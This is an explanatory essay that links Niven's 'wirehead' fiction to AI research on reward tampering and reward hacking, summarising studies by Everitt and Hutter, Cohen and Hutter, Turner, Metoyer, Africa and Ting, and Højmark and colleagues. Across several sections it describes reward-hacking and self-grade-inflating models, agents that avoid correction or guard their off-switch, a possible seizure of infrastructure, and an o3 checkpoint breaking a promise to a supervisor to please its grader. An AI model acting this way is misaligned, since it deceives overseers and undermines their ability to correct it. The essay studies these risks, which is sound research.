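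Pearce's essay captions a picture "A rodent wirehead", applying the slang to the animals that inspired the fiction. Anyone who first meets the word there could easily suppose that it came from the rat experiments rather than from Niven. Yampolskiy's abstract, which refers to neuroscience, could leave the same impression. An AI researcher who needs a reference for the term may also feel more comfortable citing a psychology journal than a magazine story about organ thieves. Nothing in Africa and Ting's paper shows that any of this influenced them, but they could have picked up the word without reading Niven, since AI researchers had been using it for more than two decades.

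Forgetting that Niven coined "wirehead" matters less than forgetting who coined most terms, because his own stories explain wireheads by referring to an experiment in which rats pressed a lever for current and ignored everything else until they died. A researcher who traced "wireheading" back to the Known Space stories would therefore still find the rats, along with the same mistake about what the first experiment had found.

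## Niven's devices compared with reward-seeking AI agents

Wireheading has an exact definition for machines, so it is possible to check how well Niven's depiction fits them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one could alter its sensors to always report the maximum reward.

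Their model separates the reward the judge gives from the reward the program receives. The judge looks at the state of the world, s, and scores it with a function u, which captures what the designers want. The program never sees this score directly. It receives

r = d(u(s))

where d stands for whatever lies between the judge and the program, such as sensors and wiring. Normally d changes nothing, so a −1 from the judge arrives as −1. But d is part of the world, and the program's actions can change it. The program wireheads if it replaces d with a function that returns 1 whatever the judge decides. Jennison's droud does the same job, because it gives him the same pleasure whether he eats or starves. (This comparison, like the others with Niven's characters below, is not the researchers' own.)

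In this model, a reinforcement learning agent picks the action with the highest expected r. Everitt and Hutter contrast it with a "utility agent", which picks the action with the highest expected u(s). A utility agent gains nothing by faking r, because it doesn't use r to choose its actions. Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to people who are offered the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which provides pleasant delusions and makes its user useless to the real world. Only the reinforcement learning agent would get in.

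Somebody has to write down a utility agent's u, which is hard when the goal is as vague as making people happy. Everitt and Hutter therefore propose an agent that treats each reward as evidence about what u is. This doesn't help by itself. In one of their examples, the agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. It can lose on purpose, rig its sensor to report 1, and conclude from that reading that losing is worth 1.

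Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to forbid any action after which the agent would expect rewards that don't match its existing beliefs about u. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers a neutral position worth 0. In a small simulation, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum, while the restricted agent could usually choose only states with working sensors. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. The remedy removes only the agent's own incentive to wirehead, and they point out that someone else might still wirehead the agent, as Jennison's killer did to him.

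### Wireheading, reward tampering and reward hacking

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses "reward tampering" to mean an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. An agent can tamper with its reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a score, or with the information that program receives. For example, a parcel-sorting robot could rewrite its scoring program so that every parcel earned a million points, or it could hold a photograph of full bins in front of the camera.

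Reward hacking, the broader class, doesn't require tampering. If the robot spent all day taking one parcel out of the bin and putting it back, it would earn a point each time from a counter that was working properly.

Researchers disagree about how to classify wireheading. In 2016 Everitt and Hutter used the word for a program that alters its sensors. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues mentioned it as others' name for tampering with the reward function or its output. Africa and Ting count it as one kind of reward hacking. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) equates it with reward tampering and contrasts it with "farming", which is what the robot does with its one parcel. The disagreement is mostly about names, since the three later papers all distinguish interfering with a reward measure from exploiting one that works.

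### When rewiring pays

Suppose the robot earns 0.6 points a step by sorting honestly. Rewiring its counter takes two steps, during which it earns nothing, and afterwards it gets 1 point a step. Over ten steps, sorting earns 6 points and rewiring earns 8. Over T steps, sorting earns 0.6T and rewiring earns T − 2, so rewiring earns more when T is greater than 5.

A robot that gives less weight to later rewards is less likely to rewire. If it values each step's reward at a fraction γ of the previous step's, rewiring yields more total discounted reward over an unlimited future only when γ is above about 0.77 (γ² > 0.6). Africa and Ting prove a stronger result for an agent that can tamper instantly, at any time, and get the maximum reward. As long as honest work always yields less than the maximum, tampering is better however little weight the agent gives to future rewards.

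Short-sightedness keeps Jennison on the wire, but it would stop this robot from installing one, because installation takes two steps that earn no reward.

So far the robot has judged each plan by the reward it would receive. Now suppose it judges both plans by its present reward function, which gives points for sorting parcels. Sorting still scores 6. Rewiring scores 0, because the robot sorts nothing during the two steps it spends rewiring and has no reason to sort anything afterwards. The robot therefore chooses not to rewire, even though it knows that it would receive the maximum reward afterwards.

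Everitt and colleagues call this design "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function, and trace it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. Louis Wu similarly puts his present wishes ahead of his later ones when he gives his droud to Chmeee to smash.

An agent that protects its present goals may also resist its designers' attempts to correct them. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the designers have mistakenly rewarded an agent for collecting rocks instead of diamonds, and a user will correct the mistake if the agent passes by. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, and collects both. An agent that judges outcomes by its present goals, and foresees the correction, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A third agent also judges by its present goals but plans as if they will never change. It has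 no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, so the user corrects the mistake and the agent ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

None of this stops the robot from holding up the photograph, because an unchanged reward function can still receive false information. Everitt and colleagues propose separate remedies for this problem.

### Would a wireheaded machine sit still?

A wireheaded robot that behaved like Jennison would sit against a wall until its battery ran out, and its owner would lose some money. But suppose the owner notices the unsorted parcels and switches the robot off after four steps. Rewiring then earns the robot only 2 points, fewer than it would have earned by sorting. A robot that can foresee this has a reason to hide the unsorted parcels or guard the switch.

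Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, argue informally that stable wireheading "could plausibly require asserting control over all existing infrastructure". Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain why an agent might want to wirehead at all. People send the agent a large reward when something in the world satisfies them, and leave it to work out what that was. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the reward being sent, and no observation can prove it wrong.

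Jennison doesn't illustrate this danger well, because with the current on he can't plan even as far as his next meal. Cohen and Hutter's agent has to plan well enough to defend its reward against everyone who might interrupt it. Jennison better illustrates some of the simple learners that researchers have actually built.

Metoyer trained agents on a puzzle in which they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Metoyer rewarded them for reaching the goal and for satisfying three artificial "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. An agent's drive was the sum of the squares of its needs, so it started at 0.75, and the needs-based reward at each step was the amount by which the drive fell. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no agent could get more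 than 0.75 from them. Metoyer then gave some of the agents a button that reset all three needs to zero.

Without the button, 71 of 80 training runs solved the puzzle, compared with only 2 of 80 with it. In another puzzle, the figures were 20 of 20 without the button and 0 of 20 with it.

The cap should have made the button fairly harmless. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first puzzle, and on all of them an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and also solving the puzzle. The agents with the button earned about 0.7. They missed out on reward as well as failing at the task, as Jennison did by starving.

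The agents' actions, however, were close to random, and in two of the four settings they pressed the button less often than an agent choosing at random would. Metoyer therefore thinks it safer to say that they failed to learn the task than that they learned to tamper.

Adding a penalty for pressing the button fixed the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, the agents solved the puzzle in 3 of 20 runs, and with a penalty of 0.1 they solved it in all 20, although Metoyer had predicted that they would keep pressing and fail. Louis's timer may help him for a similar reason, since it makes every new session a nuisance to start.

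### The tasp as a training method

People who train AI systems give high scores to the behaviour they want, much as Nessus can reward obedience with the tasp. Training often goes wrong because the learner becomes attached to something that merely accompanies the reward. Prill, for example, becomes devoted to Louis, although Nessus is the one with the tasp. Similarly, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that got reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

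The comparison is weaker on what reward is and how it affects behavior. A tasp gives pleasure, while reinforcement learning does not require the agent to enjoy its reward signal. Nessus also has to keep the tasp at hand because Prill obeys to get more of that pleasure, but a language model usually keeps behaving as its developers trained it to after they stop scoring it.

Some training methods now have language models assess their own answers, which is like giving the learner partial control of the tasp. Africa and Ting tested what happens when a model's grade for itself is also its reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. In some runs, the model received its own grades as reward. In others, it graded itself but received an outside score, and in control runs it received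 the outside score without grading itself. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control group. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades counted as reward and by 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the inflation was plain overconfidence. The incentive did less damage on tasks with clear answers. On film reviews, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.20, and Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades.

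This experiment can't show whether a model would try to seize control of its reward, because Africa and Ting had already given it that control, and giving itself a high grade took no ingenuity. The models could also learn to do this without wanting reward, because training strengthens whatever behavior comes before a high score, and here a high grade always produced one.

### Refusing the droud

A person in Known Space can know exactly what the wire does and still refuse it. Someone who cares about their friends or their work can foresee neglecting both once wired, which is a good reason to refuse, however pleasant the current would be.

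Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar argument about machines in 2022. Suppose a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the steps that led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward, because the robot wasn't thinking about reward. Later the robot may become clever enough to realise that it could press its own reward button. But it would leave the button alone, because it would also realise that pressing it would train it to press again and to stop collecting rubbish, which it cares about by then. Turner concluded that reward shapes an agent's goals but doesn't usually become one of them.

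A robot like this makes the same decision as Everitt and colleagues' agent, which judges the future by its current goals. Everitt and colleagues would design an agent to reason this way, while Turner expected ordinary training to produce one.

Louis's history suggests one way this could fail. He had lived for two centuries without becoming an addict when somebody used a tasp on him in a park. An AI that accidentally pressed its reward button early in training would be in much the same position, because training would make it more likely to press it again. Turner accepts this and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do.

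Language models already reward hack a great deal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes a test in which the rate was 80%, and still 70% when the prompt added "Please do not reward hack." But a model that cheats on a task may have learned only that this kind of cheating works. Turner makes this point in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, adding that the original argument wasn't about models that find unintended solutions.

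A better objection is that language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore reason about reward from the start, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning whenever it leads to a high score. Turner has since acknowledged that he overlooked this in 2022.

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, tested whether AI models seek reward. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cites Turner for the point that a model can earn high reward without thinking about reward at all, in which case it doesn't count as reward-seeking.

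A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically when the users' and grader's preferences match, so the researchers made those preferences conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader preferred, the model was reward-seeking. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and a fictional EU law.

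They did this at four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The model sided more with the grader at later stages, though this trend was strong on some tests and uncertain on others. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then could finish its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

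| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's belief about its grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In another example, a late-stage model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones.

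These results count against Turner's expectation, at least for language models. More training seems to have made o3 more eager to please the grader, who holds the tasp in this comparison. But the results don't show that o3 would take the tasp for itself. Turner was writing about agents that would choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward, and a model that breaks a promise in order to finish its work hasn't made that choice. The test also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues think that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize the reward process, but the promise test gave o3 only a forbidden editing tool.
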